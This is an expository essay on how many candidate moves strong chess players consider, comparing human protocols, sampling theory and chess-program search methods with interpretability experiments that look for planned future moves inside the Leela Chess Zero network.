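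The Einstellung effect adds less to the count than it might seem to. De Groot's rules count a move only once a player names it and tries it, so saying that he is looking for something better adds nothing to his total. But he can name a move and give it very little attention. Counting only moves to which the player imagined a reply halves S21's total and doesn't change C2's. If other players fall between these two, an average of five named moves could include as few as two or three seriously examined moves or as many as five.

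In a position where a familiar solution works, a player could consider only one candidate move, even after spending several minutes looking for another solution.

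## How many alternatives a search needs, in theory and in chess programs

If chess players consider only four or five moves because their memory is small and their thinking slow, a machine has no reason to do the same. But a short list may also be a sensible way to use limited time, in which case any searcher short of time should keep one. Mathematicians and programmers have both studied how many moves a search should consider, and programmers have tried nearly every number from one to all of them.

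### The arithmetic of branching

A searcher that considers b moves at each of d plies has to follow b^d lines. The rules allow about 40 moves in a middlegame position, and considering 40 moves at each of five plies produces 102,400,000 lines. Considering only four produces 1,024. A searcher that keeps to four moves can look 13 plies ahead and still follow fewer lines than one that looks five plies ahead with 40.

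A human player doesn't have time to search even the smaller tree. Gobet and Charness cite an estimate by Charness that moderately skilled players generate about four moves a minute while analysing. At that rate, 1,024 lines would take more than four hours. A whole game is still far too large to search, since four moves at each of the 76 plies in an average master game would give 4^76 lines, a number with 46 digits.

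If a short list of candidate moves leaves out the best one, searching the others more deeply won't find it. S21 never considered starting with the winning capture in position A, so he compared only worse moves.

Omitting good moves later in a line also causes errors. A searcher that overlooks one of its own later moves undervalues the line and may reject a good first move. If it overlooks a reply by the opponent, it overvalues the line and may choose a losing move. If a list of four candidates contains the right move 95 percent of the time and the misses are independent, the searcher will have all five moves of a five-ply principal variation on its lists only 77 percent of the time.

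### How many options to sample

In the simplest mathematical version of the problem, which has no tree, a person must choose one of many options, knows nothing about them beforehand, and can take only a limited number of samples. Sampling many options once each is called breadth, and sampling a few options many times is called depth. In 2020, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues worked out the best way to divide samples between the two. *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* describes an experiment in which participants faced the same problem when choosing the best of several dozen apricot suppliers.

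Suppose each sample is one apricot, either good or bad, and that a supplier's share of good apricots is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The buyer decides in advance to take k apricots from each of m suppliers, and then chooses the supplier with the most good ones. The chance that the next apricot from that supplier is good is

```
(E + 1) / (k + 2)

where E = k − [ (1/(k+1))^m + (2/(k+1))^m + ... + (k/(k+1))^m ]
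```

E is the average number of good apricots in the best supplier's sample. A larger m raises the chance that some supplier does very well, while a larger k makes a good result more trustworthy. The buyer has to trade one for the other, because m times k can't exceed the budget.

| Budget | Suppliers × apricots from each | Chance that the next apricot is good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | **4 × 1** | 65% |
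| 4 | 2 × 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 1 × 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 16 × 1 | 67% |
| 16 | **8 × 2** | 74% |
| 16 | **4 × 4** | 74% |
| 16 | 2 × 8 | 65% |
| 100 | 100 × 1 | 67% |
| 100 | 20 × 5 | 85% |
| 100 | **10 × 10** | 87% |
| 100 | 5 × 20 | 82% |

With four samples, the buyer should try four suppliers once each. With 100, he should try about ten, however many suppliers there are. In the 2020 theory generally, a searcher with a very small budget should use each sample on a different option. At larger budgets the best strategy changes sharply, and the best number of options then grows with the square root of the budget. The table also shows that the exact number can matter little. With 16 samples, four suppliers do as well as eight to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so the theory gives little reason to prefer either number at that budget.

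The best number of alternatives also depends on how common good options are. According to *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, it is best to concentrate on a few options when most are good and to consider more when most are bad. People come close to the best policy and adjust to both the budget and the quality of the options. This is evidence against a fixed human limit on the number of alternatives, at least when the alternatives are suppliers that participants can see.

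*Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) studies a related problem, in which the decision maker divides a fixed amount of time among sources of noisy evidence. When time is short, the best number of options is exactly five, whatever the decision maker believed about them beforehand. Chess players also consider five moves in position A, but this is probably a coincidence.

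Unlike both kinds of decision maker, a chess player starts out with some idea of which moves are likely to be good, because he recognizes familiar patterns. The more he can trust those patterns, the fewer moves he needs to sample. According to the same paper, people facing many alternatives quickly narrow them to between two and five, and more than six can overload them and lead to worse choices in some conditions. A short list can therefore reflect both good practice and a human limitation.

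### Deep and narrow planning

Choosing a chess move also involves a tree of later choices. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) extends the theory to trees with infinitely many branches and levels. In its example, a traveller planning a holiday chooses a country, then a city, then a museum. Each place turns out to be good or bad, and the value of a trip is the sum of the values of the places on its path. The traveller can look up a limited number of places, must decide which ones before learning about any of them, and then takes the best path found.

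A case with six samples shows why depth pays. Let each place be worth +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- If the planner looks up six countries and nothing else, at least one is almost certain to be good. The best is worth 0.97 on average, and it can never be worth more than 1.
- With two countries and two cities in each, the best path is worth 1.19 on average, because it can contain two good places.
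- A single path six levels deep is worth 0 on average, since the planner has nothing to choose between.

Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that when half the places are good, searching two branches at every level is best for any budget, and searching one or three is much worse. Wider search was better mainly when fewer than a tenth of the places were good or when the planner had fewer than ten samples. But when good places were very rare and the budget was small, the width made little difference.

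They then let the planner use one width near the top of the tree and another further down. With a large budget, the best plan was usually to start two paths and follow each without further branching. This is narrower than the search of any player in the chess protocols, except the few who considered a single move.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in chess.

- **The planner chooses at every level.** In chess, the opponent chooses at every second ply and looks for the reply that hurts most. A player who follows one reply to each move will often believe a line that a different reply refutes.
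- **Rewards add up along the path.** A chess line has no value until the player judges the position at its end. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that adding up rewards favours depth. When they made later rewards count for less, two branches remained best as long as each level kept more than about 90 percent of the weight of the one before, but at around half, breadth won.
- **All the branches look alike beforehand**, and learning about one says nothing about its neighbours. Chess moves differ in promise from the start, and one threat can refute a dozen of them.
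- **The planner gets no feedback until every sample is spent.** A chess player learns something from each line and uses it to choose the next.

Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote conjecture that deep search remains close to optimal with feedback and with related branches, though they expect feedback to favor somewhat more breadth. Their model gives good reason to think that ignoring most of a large tree can be rational, even for a planner with perfect memory. However, it is a poor guide to how many moves to consider in chess, mainly because it doesn't include an opponent.

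### Programs with a fixed list

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described two search strategies for chess programs. A type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth, while a type B program selects which lines to explore and follows each one until the position is quiet.

Shannon thought type A would be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves, three moves by each side lead to roughly a billion positions, and a computer that evaluated a million positions a second would need more than 16 minutes for one move. He contrasted this with one of de Groot's protocols, in which a master examined 16 lines and 44 positions.

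Shannon's type B program was less selective than a human player at the start. It would consider every first move, so its total count would equal the number of legal moves. After that, it would consider only the more forceful replies and become more selective the deeper it searched. Shannon warned against screening out moves that merely look bad, such as those that leave a piece open to capture, because they are often very strong. He wanted the program to favour checks, captures and attacks, regardless of how they looked at first. In position A, such a screen would have kept the winning bishop capture, which many human players passed over.

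Later programmers went further and also limited the number of first moves their programs considered. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy* lists how many moves three early programs considered at each level of the search. Multiplying a program's numbers together gives the largest number of lines it could follow.

| Program | Moves considered at each successive ply | Lines at most |
|---|---|---|
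| Bernstein | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2,401 |
| Kotok-McCarthy | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 48 |
| Greenblatt's Mac Hack | 15, 15, 9, 9, 7, and so on | 127,575 after five plies |

With 30 legal moves at each turn, a full-width program would have to search 810,000 lines to look four plies ahead. The Kotok-McCarthy program came closest to a human player in the size of its search. It explored four first moves and at most 48 lines, while the master whom Shannon cited explored 16 lines. Newell and Simon thought the program was probably the best of its time. It gave every legal move a quick static check before choosing which ones to explore, much as a strong player might dismiss moves at a glance without mentioning them. Greenblatt's later program explored nearly four times as many first moves.

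A program can also search narrowly without a fixed limit on how many moves it considers. Newell and Simon describe one that looked only for checkmates and first tried the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. In one position from a real game, it found a mate eight moves deep after examining 52 branches. The tree stayed narrow because the opponent had so few replies, which is also why human players can follow forcing lines so far.

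### Why the full-width programs won

The Northwestern University program Chess won the first three North American computer chess championships with a selective search that kept the "best-n" moves. But David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote it, grew unhappy with how it picked those moves. They rewrote the program for the 1973 championship and switched to full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, the new version won that tournament after little testing. It lost to a selective program, CHAOS, at the first world computer chess championship in 1974, but a successor won the second in 1977.

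This doesn't isolate the effect of width, because Slate and Atkin replaced almost everything else at the same time, and their later versions also remembered positions they had already searched. But other programmers also switched to full-width search, and by the end of the 1970s most of the leading programs used it.

The main reason is that a full-width program can use *alpha-beta pruning* to skip lines that can't affect its choice. Suppose White has 40 moves and Black has 40 replies to each, which makes 1,600 lines. The program examines all 40 replies to White's first move and finds that the move at least keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds that Black's first reply wins a piece. It can skip the other 39 replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. If the program starts with White's best move and always finds a refutation of the others at once,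 it needs to examine only 40 + 39 = 79 lines.

Pruning can reduce the number of lines to about the square root of the full number. With 40 moves at each of five plies, the best case is 65,599 lines instead of 102,400,000. A program that considered only about nine moves at each ply would examine a similar number of lines, but it might not find a move as good as the one a complete search would choose, whereas pruning guarantees one.

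The saving depends on trying good moves first. A program that always tried the worst moves first would save nothing. A full-width program therefore needs much the same knowledge as a selective one, but it uses that knowledge to order moves rather than discard them. Mistakes in that knowledge make a full-width search slower, whereas they can make a selective program discard a good move without searching it.

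Search speed determines which mistake does less harm. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched hundreds of millions of positions per second and could have covered 65,599 lines in less than a thousandth of a second. A human player considering four moves a minute would need 11 days to cover them. Shannon anticipated this when he advised against designing a program "in our own image", because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognition.

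Most of today's programs are still closer to type A, though with some of the selectivity of type B. A common technique is late-move reduction, in which the engine searches moves near the end of its ordering less deeply and searches one more fully only if it does surprisingly well. Such an engine considers every first move, far more than a human player would, but it spends so little effort on most of them that the distribution of its effort would look much more human.

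### AlphaZero's rule

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on whose design Leela is based, has no fixed list either. It divides its effort through a rule known as PUCT. Each simulation is one trip down the tree to a new position, which the network evaluates. At every step of the trip, the program takes the move with the highest score:

```
score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)
```

Q is the average result predicted so far for the move, and P is the probability that the policy network gives it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is how many of those took this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The program tries a move with a high P early, but the second term shrinks with each try, so the program keeps returning to the move only if its results are good.

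If all the moves turn out equally good, the program visits them roughly in proportion to P, so after 900 simulations a move with a probability of 10 percent would have about 90 visits. If that move instead scores 0.3 worse than the favourite, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and c is 2, the program will visit it fewer than 20 times. Four times as many simulations would only about double that number, because the second term grows with the square root of N.

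The number of candidates in such a search, and therefore any comparison with a human total, depends on how many visits a move needs to count as a candidate. A move with a probability of 1 percent may get eight or nine visits out of 900, which is more than many candidates get from a human player but only about a hundredth of the program's search.

The rule works less well with few simulations. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's search is then not guaranteed to improve on the network's own move probabilities. A program with 16 simulations and 56 legal moves can try at most 16 of the moves, and it may try each of those too few times to learn which is best.

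### Halving the list

Gumbel AlphaZero, a later version, returns to a short list to handle small simulation budgets. As *MiniZero* (2023) describes it, the program adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each move's raw network score and keeps the k moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing k different moves according to the network's probabilities. The program then applies *sequential halving*, in which it gives every move on the list the same number of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats this until one move is left.

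According to *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025), with a budget of N simulations and K starting moves, each remaining move gets N / (moves left × log₂ K) simulations per round, rounded down. Every round therefore uses about the same number of simulations. In *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), the schedule for a program that designs chemical processes starts with 16 options and uses 200 simulations.

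| Round | Options left | Simulations for each | Simulations in the round | Running total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 48 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 56 | 49 |

The last round gets the simulations left over from rounding. The search considers 16 options, but the two finalists together receive 98 of the 200 simulations, or about half. The eight options that drop out first share 24.

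*Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies the method to quantum circuits, explains that AlphaZero's rule is designed to limit cumulative regret, while halving is designed to limit simple regret. Cumulative regret is the loss added up over every trial, as if simulating a bad move did harm in the actual game. Simple regret is the loss from the final choice alone. It is the better measure for a player thinking at the board, since analysing a bad move only uses up time.

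The method suits cases with far more possible actions than simulations, such as that of a human player with 56 legal moves and eight or nine episodes. If its value estimates are accurate, the program's choice is on average at least as good as a move drawn from the network's probabilities. But the guarantee doesn't cover moves the program never sampled, and a list of four will usually leave out the best move if the network gives it a tiny probability.

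Tartakower's protocol on position C closely fits a halving schedule. With four moves and a budget of 16 tries, the program would try each move twice, drop two, and try each of the others four times. Tartakower divided his first eight starts among four moves and his last eight between two. In an obituary quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Adriaan de Groot*, Gobet writes that players typically reduce their moves or plans to two during the exploration phase, then analyse those two in detail.

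Other players did not follow this schedule. W2 hardly narrowed her list in position A. Gobet's masters often analysed one move five times in a row, whereas halving always keeps at least two moves under consideration until the end. The masters could also stop as soon as they were satisfied, but the program's budget is fixed in advance.

The biggest difference is that sequential halving never brings back a move it has dropped. Cortlever returned to his rejected rook move in position B once he saw how to combine it with another idea. A halving program that had dropped the rook move after the first round could not have used that discovery.

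## Working out the number to expect from a network

A strong player considers three to five moves over about ten minutes. To compare that total with the number of candidates at one layer of a network, we first have to convert it into the number of moves the player considers at once.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used a language model trained on board games to guide an outer tree search. They called its budget of roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision comparable to that of human players, but this overstates how much people search. Gobet's masters mentioned 58 positions on average, none of his 48 players went beyond 177, and even Campitelli's two masters visited only a few hundred in half an hour.

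*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the first moves that language models consider in their written reasoning about a board game simpler than chess, but compared the models with people on search depth. Estimating the number of candidates inside one forward pass requires combining separate findings, and several of the steps below are inferences that go beyond those findings.

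### From a total to a number at one moment

Players analyse one line at a time and set other moves aside for later. The protocols don't record which moves those are, but a player who leaves a move and later comes back to it has probably kept something about it in memory.

This suggests a rule of thumb in which a move counts as live from the start of its first episode to the end of its last, and the move the player finally chooses counts as live until he plays it. De Groot and Gobet did not use this rule, but their records are detailed enough to apply it to three players.

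S21's protocol, which Gobet printed with times, gives an example. He first tried the knight capture on d5 after 3 minutes 36 seconds and last looked at it just before 7 minutes 25 seconds. He first tried pushing the b-pawn at 4 minutes 24 seconds and eventually played it. When he considered moving his knight to c4, shortly before 7 minutes, he had not yet dropped either of the other two moves, so he had three candidates.

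| Player | Position | Total count | Most moves live at once | Average number live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S21 | A | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| C2 | A | 4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Cortlever | B, first move | 7 | 3 | 2.2 |

*S21's average is over time. The other two are over fresh starts.*

The total counts differ by a factor of two, but all three players had at most three moves live at once. Three protocols are very few, and these players returned to earlier moves fairly often. W2, who hardly ever returned to a move, had only one live move at a time in position A. In position C, she examined the move she eventually played once, in the middle of the session, so from then on she usually had two live moves.

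The rule can also be wrong in both directions, because a player may forget a move and later think of it again from scratch, or may remember a rejected move without returning to it.

### What short-term memory allows

The capacity of short-term memory gives a separate estimate. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold about seven chunks. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four, and Gobet tentatively gave the same figure in his study of the Swiss players. The template theory allows only three for visual material.

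In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson tested these numbers with four masters, four Class B players and four novices. The players saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory, either with real pieces or on a computer screen. Like Chase and Simon, Gobet and Clarkson treated a two-second pause as the boundary between chunks. They ignored pieces placed on their own because many were guesses.

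On the screen, all three groups averaged fewer than three chunks, and often closer to two. With real pieces, the masters and Class B players averaged 4.5 and 4.8 chunks in positions from games. Gobet and Clarkson think these numbers are too high, because a hand can hold only so many pieces. The masters' advantage came mainly from holding larger chunks, not many more of them.

Suppose each candidate move waiting its turn, together with its verdict, takes up one chunk, and the line under analysis takes up at least one. A capacity of four chunks leaves room for at most three waiting candidates, and a capacity of two leaves room for one. Including the move he is analysing, the player would have two to four candidates in mind. The best estimate is two or three, which fits the returns in the protocols.

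The weak point is the assumption that each candidate move takes up one chunk. The experiments measured groups of pieces, and a candidate move may need more space or less. One familiar pattern might suggest two moves, so that both fit into a single chunk.

A player can also recall more than he has in mind at any moment. The masters' episodes lasted more than a minute on average, which is plenty of time to store a judgment of each move in long-term memory. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued in 1995 that experts use long-term memory so flexibly that a fixed limit on short-term memory hardly constrains them. Gobet and Clarkson cite the small numbers they found as evidence against this view. But even if Ericsson and Kintsch are right, a judgment that the player has stored and isn't using should count toward the total, not toward the number he has in mind at once.

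### If a forward pass is like a whole decision

A forward pass and a human decision both begin with a position and end with a move. Leela's training strengthens the comparison, because the policy head learns to reproduce the result of a complete search. On this view, a network that searched like a strong player would represent three to five moves across all its layers, with two or three at a typical layer. Some would appear early and fade, and others would replace them.

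The Leela network, though, has only 15 layers in which to carry out such a sequence. Gobet's masters went through about nine episodes, and the longest line in each averaged five plies, for a total of roughly 45 plies in sequence. Nobody knows how many plies a layer can handle, but if each layer could extend one line by one ply, 15 layers would be enough for only three five-ply lines, with none left for returning to any of them. A network that considered five candidates to that depth would have to work on several at once.

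Memory also works differently in a network. A player can store a verdict on a move in long-term memory and stop thinking about it. A network's weights don't change during a forward pass, so it can keep an intermediate result only in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. If later layers need the verdict on a rejected move, that verdict has to be present in the activations of the layers in between, where a researcher might detect it.

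Because of both differences, a network's simultaneous count should be closer to its total than a player's is. The whole-decision comparison therefore predicts two or three candidates at one layer if the network works on them one at a time, and three to five if it works on them together.

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's preferred move often changes from layer to layer while its probabilities stay about equally spread out. The network could be considering one move after another, but it could also be applying a series of better and better rules of thumb, so counting every change as a new candidate would be a mistake. Their reading at the input already has a preferred move, before the squares have exchanged any information and so before the network can have examined any move's consequences.

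### If it is like a first glance

In some ways, a forward pass resembles a player's first impression more than ten minutes of thought. The pass is over quickly, and the network can't go back to an earlier step. Gobet notes that players who see a position for five seconds report very little search afterwards.

There is no count of the moves that occur to a player within seconds, so the nearest guide is the Budapest players' written lists. A reasonable prediction is that the network considers about three candidates, though anything from one to four would be unsurprising. The candidates should be present together, because a player recognises them from patterns and does not work through them in turn. The total number of candidates would then be nearly equal to the number present at once, and the network would not return to a move after dropping it.

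A first glance may still include future moves. Gobet suggests that strong players learn to associate sequences of moves with patterns of pieces, so that several plies can come to mind without much conscious search. A network could likewise learn to associate an arrangement of pieces with a three-move combination. It would then contain traces of the third move even if it had not compared any candidate moves.

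### If it is like one position in a longer search

When Leela plays normally, the outer program runs the network on each new position it reaches. One pass through the network then corresponds to a person imagining a single position in the middle of a line. Gobet estimates that people can process perhaps eight such positions a minute, and the masters in his study averaged 4.8.

At an imagined position, a player usually continues with one move, though Newell and Simon's club player sometimes mentioned two or three before following one. By this comparison, a network would consider one candidate in most passes and occasionally two or three, but it wouldn't consider them one after another across its layers. Its output might still give high probabilities to several moves, because the outer search needs suggestions to compare.

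On this view, a master who visits 58 positions does the work of about 58 passes, whereas under the whole-decision comparison a single pass would have to do all of that work.

| A forward pass compared with | Total count, all layers | Simultaneous count, one layer | Candidates one after another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole decision | 3 to 5 | 2 or 3 in turn, 3 to 5 in parallel | Yes, if the network takes them in turn |
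| A first glance | About 3 (1 to 4) | About the same | Not expected |
| One position in an outer search | Usually 1, sometimes 2 or 3 | The same | No |

*These are inferences from the human studies, not measurements of networks.*

A researcher who found two or three candidates at one layer could not tell from the number alone which comparison was right, because it would fit every row of the table. Finding a candidate that disappears and returns, or separate follow-up moves for each of several candidates, would be more informative.

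The whole-decision figures are the right starting point for testing whether a network searches, because only a network that searches compares the outcomes of different moves within the forward pass itself. If the network relies on recognition, the first-glance figures describe what to expect.

### Adjusting for the position

If only one move is legal, the number of candidates is one under every comparison. A position with one clearly winning move may have more candidates, because the player or network may have to examine other moves to establish that the winning one is best. Most of Gobet's masters considered no more than three moves in position A, so one to three is a sensible total to expect from a network, with one or two at a single layer.

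Where no move stands out, the total should rise to five or six, or higher if the right comparison is a player who uses a full half hour. A human player would probably still consider only two or three moves at once, because his memory doesn't expand when the position becomes harder, but a network could consider more at once as the total rises.

A researcher can sort positions in advance by how Leela's outer search divides its visits among the first moves. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares, a convenient summary is

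```
effective number of moves = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)
```

Two moves with half the visits each give an effective number of 2, and four with a quarter each give 4. Sandmann and colleagues ran such a search on puzzles with one clearly best move that an inner layer had found but the final output had missed. On average, 93 percent of the visits went to the right move. A share of that size gives about 1.15.

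This number measures how divided the search was at the end, not how many moves it had to examine along the way. A researcher can use it to separate forced positions from open ones, then choose the human figure that suits each group. Sorting the positions by the policy network's own output would be circular.

The choice of positions can also bias the count. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Traces of two moves in these puzzles are evidence about how the network handles two good options, but they can't show that it usually considers two. Puzzles with a single solution bias the count toward one.

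The human and network counts also have to follow the same rule. If a researcher counts only candidates for which the network also represents a later move, the human count should include only moves to which the player imagined a reply. That number can be much smaller, so the lower end of each range is the better guide.

### A network need not share human limits

A player can hold perhaps two to four chunks in mind at once. Each layer of the Leela network has 768 numbers for every square, or 49,152 for the whole board, and it processes all the squares in parallel. Nothing in that design limits the network to three or four candidates.

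Schultz and colleagues show how much the number of moves a network considers can depend on training. Their language model learned to write down a value for every legal move, and in tests it left out almost none. They also trained a version to write out a search tree with two to five moves at each step, as the prompt specified. It produced a tree of the requested shape for 99.6 percent of 5,980 sampled positions. The model wrote these lists and trees piece by piece, so they don't reveal how many moves it represented at once. But its designers decided how many moves it considered, so that number doesn't reflect the limits of human memory.

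The best reply is that any searcher with little time should ignore most moves, and having only 15 layers severely limits a network's search. This supports a total well below the number of legal moves. But the maximum of three or four moves at one layer is based directly on human memory, so this argument doesn't support it.

Because of this objection, the human figure can't serve as an upper limit. A network with eight candidates in one layer could still be searching. The lower limit of two is safer because it follows from the definition of comparing alternatives, not from the human studies. Even so, the network might not represent both candidates at the same layer, since it could store its evaluation of one in another form while it processes the next.

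### The network may be stronger or weaker than the players

Sandmann and colleagues measured the strength of Leela's policy network without outer search. Its rating was 2268 in a tournament with a reference network of known rating, and between 2099 and 2306 on the website Lichess, depending on how fast the games were. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the network is probably not quite as strong as a human grandmaster.

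Lichess ratings and tournament ratings are on different scales, but Gobet's experts and masters seem to be the closest match for this network. Choosing between those two groups changes the predicted total by less than two, and the position has a larger effect. For this network, the difference in scales is therefore a reason to use a range rather than abandon the comparison.

Human counts don't cover the full range of network strengths. Schultz and colleagues estimate their model's strength without search at about 2,920 on a scale tied to chess engines. That is above any player in the protocols, and no human count exists for that level. At the low end, moves read from Leela's middle layers have a playing strength of only about 1,000 to 1,100, and those from the second-to-last layer reach 1,670. If a researcher treats an inner layer's output as a player's choice, that player is weaker than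 Gobet's Class B group.

### Few candidates do not prove search

Recognition theories also predict short lists, so finding three candidates in a network is no better evidence for search than for recognition.

Even a written search tree can be misleading. Chen and colleagues studied 14 language models playing four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board (four rows, nine columns). They used another model to turn 9,696 records of written reasoning into trees, with each first move as a branch and the imagined replies below it. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more games. After controlling for the number of first moves considered, Chen and colleagues found no detectable advantage from searching deeper.

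They then tried to predict the models' choices from the trees. For every model they could test, a formula that scored only the position right after each first move worked better than one that used the whole tree. They also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again:

- Without the closing decision and everything about the chosen move, the models changed their choice in 32 to 60 percent of turns.
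- With only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences restored, the figure fell to between 2.5 and 4.5 percent.
- Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

The models wrote down several candidate moves with continuations, but the continuations hardly influenced which moves they played. Written reasoning differs from the activations in a forward pass, and a chess network might use its deeper lines more. But the experiment shows why a list of candidates with continuations doesn't amount to search unless the continuations also affect the choice.

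Jenner said in the interview that his team's experiments don't distinguish a network that tries several moves and evaluates what follows from one that starts with an attractive checkmate and finds the move that prepares it. The second kind of network could work by considering only one candidate move.

He also described an informal test on a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the team interfered with its processing of one move, but not when they interfered with both. This would be expected if the network takes the better of two alternatives, and it is more direct evidence of comparison than any count of candidate moves. Jenner's team never extended the test to a large set of puzzles.

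Refining the human figure cannot remove the objection from recognition. A match between the network's number and the human one makes search a little more plausible only if the researcher has other evidence that the network follows up its candidates and compares the results.

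## Counting candidate moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have looked for traces of future moves inside Leela's network, but they were not trying to count candidates, and most of their experiments could have detected only one or two. We need to know how many candidates each experiment could have found before comparing its results with the three to five moves a strong player considers.

Counting the probable moves in the network's output is not a reliable way to tell how many it considered, because the network is trained to predict each move's share of visits in an outer search. Suppose the search gave 45 percent of its visits to one move, 40 percent to another and 15 percent to a third. A network that merely recognised the type of position could learn to output the same three numbers. Some visits also don't indicate that a move is promising. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the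 training games include random noise in the search's starting preferences to make it explore more.

The output can also understate how many moves the network considered. A network that examined five moves and found one much better than the rest would give that one nearly all the probability.

### Three ways to look inside

Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each square at every layer. It computes a move's final score from just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. Looking for future moves on particular squares would not work in every chess network. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that many designs fit the geometry of the game badly.

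Researchers have used three main methods:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.
- *Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then replaces the activations at one square in one layer of the first run with those from the second. If the best move becomes less likely, the network was relying on something at that square that differs between the two boards.
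- The *logit lens* turns the activations of an inner layer into move probabilities. The researcher switches off everything the later layers would add and passes the result to the part of the network that produces the output.

### One future line

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They patched each square in turn. In an early layer, the largest effect came from h6, where the two versions of the board differed. In the middle layers, the square where the rook lands on the third ply, h4, became important. In a late layer, the largest effect came from g6, where the knight lands on the first ply.

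The same pattern appeared on average over 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. Patching the landing square of the third ply in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

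Jenner and colleagues then looked at the *attention heads*, the components that pass information between squares. One of them, L12H12, often passes information from the landing square of the third ply back to that of the first. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads pass information along the moves of a particular piece. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped these heads from passing on information about what the piece could do after the third ply. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of those puzzles.

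A probe identified the landing square of the third ply with 92 percent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in such puzzles, but the experiments could reveal only one candidate move. Jenner and colleagues needed to know which future move to look for, so they chose puzzles with a single winning line, which Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. They measured how each intervention affected the best move, and trained the probe with one correct answer per puzzle. If the network also represented a second line, that line's squares would have been among the 61 others. Part of the 0.55 may come from such lines, but these measurements can't distinguish their squares from those that matter for other reasons, such as holding a defender.

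In a post about the paper he wrote with colleagues, Jenner imagined a network that examines one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falls back on a safe move it hasn't examined. He thought this arguably wouldn't count as search, though he strongly suspected that Leela's network does sometimes compare several lines.

### Two or three candidates

A commenter on the same post reasoned that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several in parallel, and asked whether anyone had evidence. Cruz looked for a second line by choosing puzzles in which the network was undecided. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and, after either one, give at least 70 percent to a single reply and then to a single follow-up. The moves at the first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded checkmates,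 because the network seems to treat them differently. This left 609 of about 4 million puzzles.

When Cruz patched the landing square of the third ply in one line (B), the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line (A). Patching A's third ply often had the opposite effect. So information at the follow-up squares of both lines influences the choice. The strength of the effect varied by puzzle type, and the four types Cruz plotted contain only 267 puzzles in total.

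The rise in A's odds may sound like a sign that the network compares the lines, but it could come from the way the network calculates probabilities. It first gives every legal move a score, then converts the scores so that they add up to 100 percent:

```
probability of A = e^(score of A) / (sum of e^(score) over all legal moves)
```

Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 50 percent, and patching lowers only B's score, by 1. B's probability falls to 27 percent and A's rises to 73 percent, so A's log odds go up by 1 even though its score hasn't changed. A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing A with an unrelated legal move, C. The logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to C's is the difference between their scores, so a change in B's score alone can't affect it.

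Choosing the higher score is a simple form of search if each score depends on where its line leads, because the network then evaluates the lines separately and picks the better one in the last step. If the scores reflect only how familiar a pattern looks, the network isn't comparing outcomes. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

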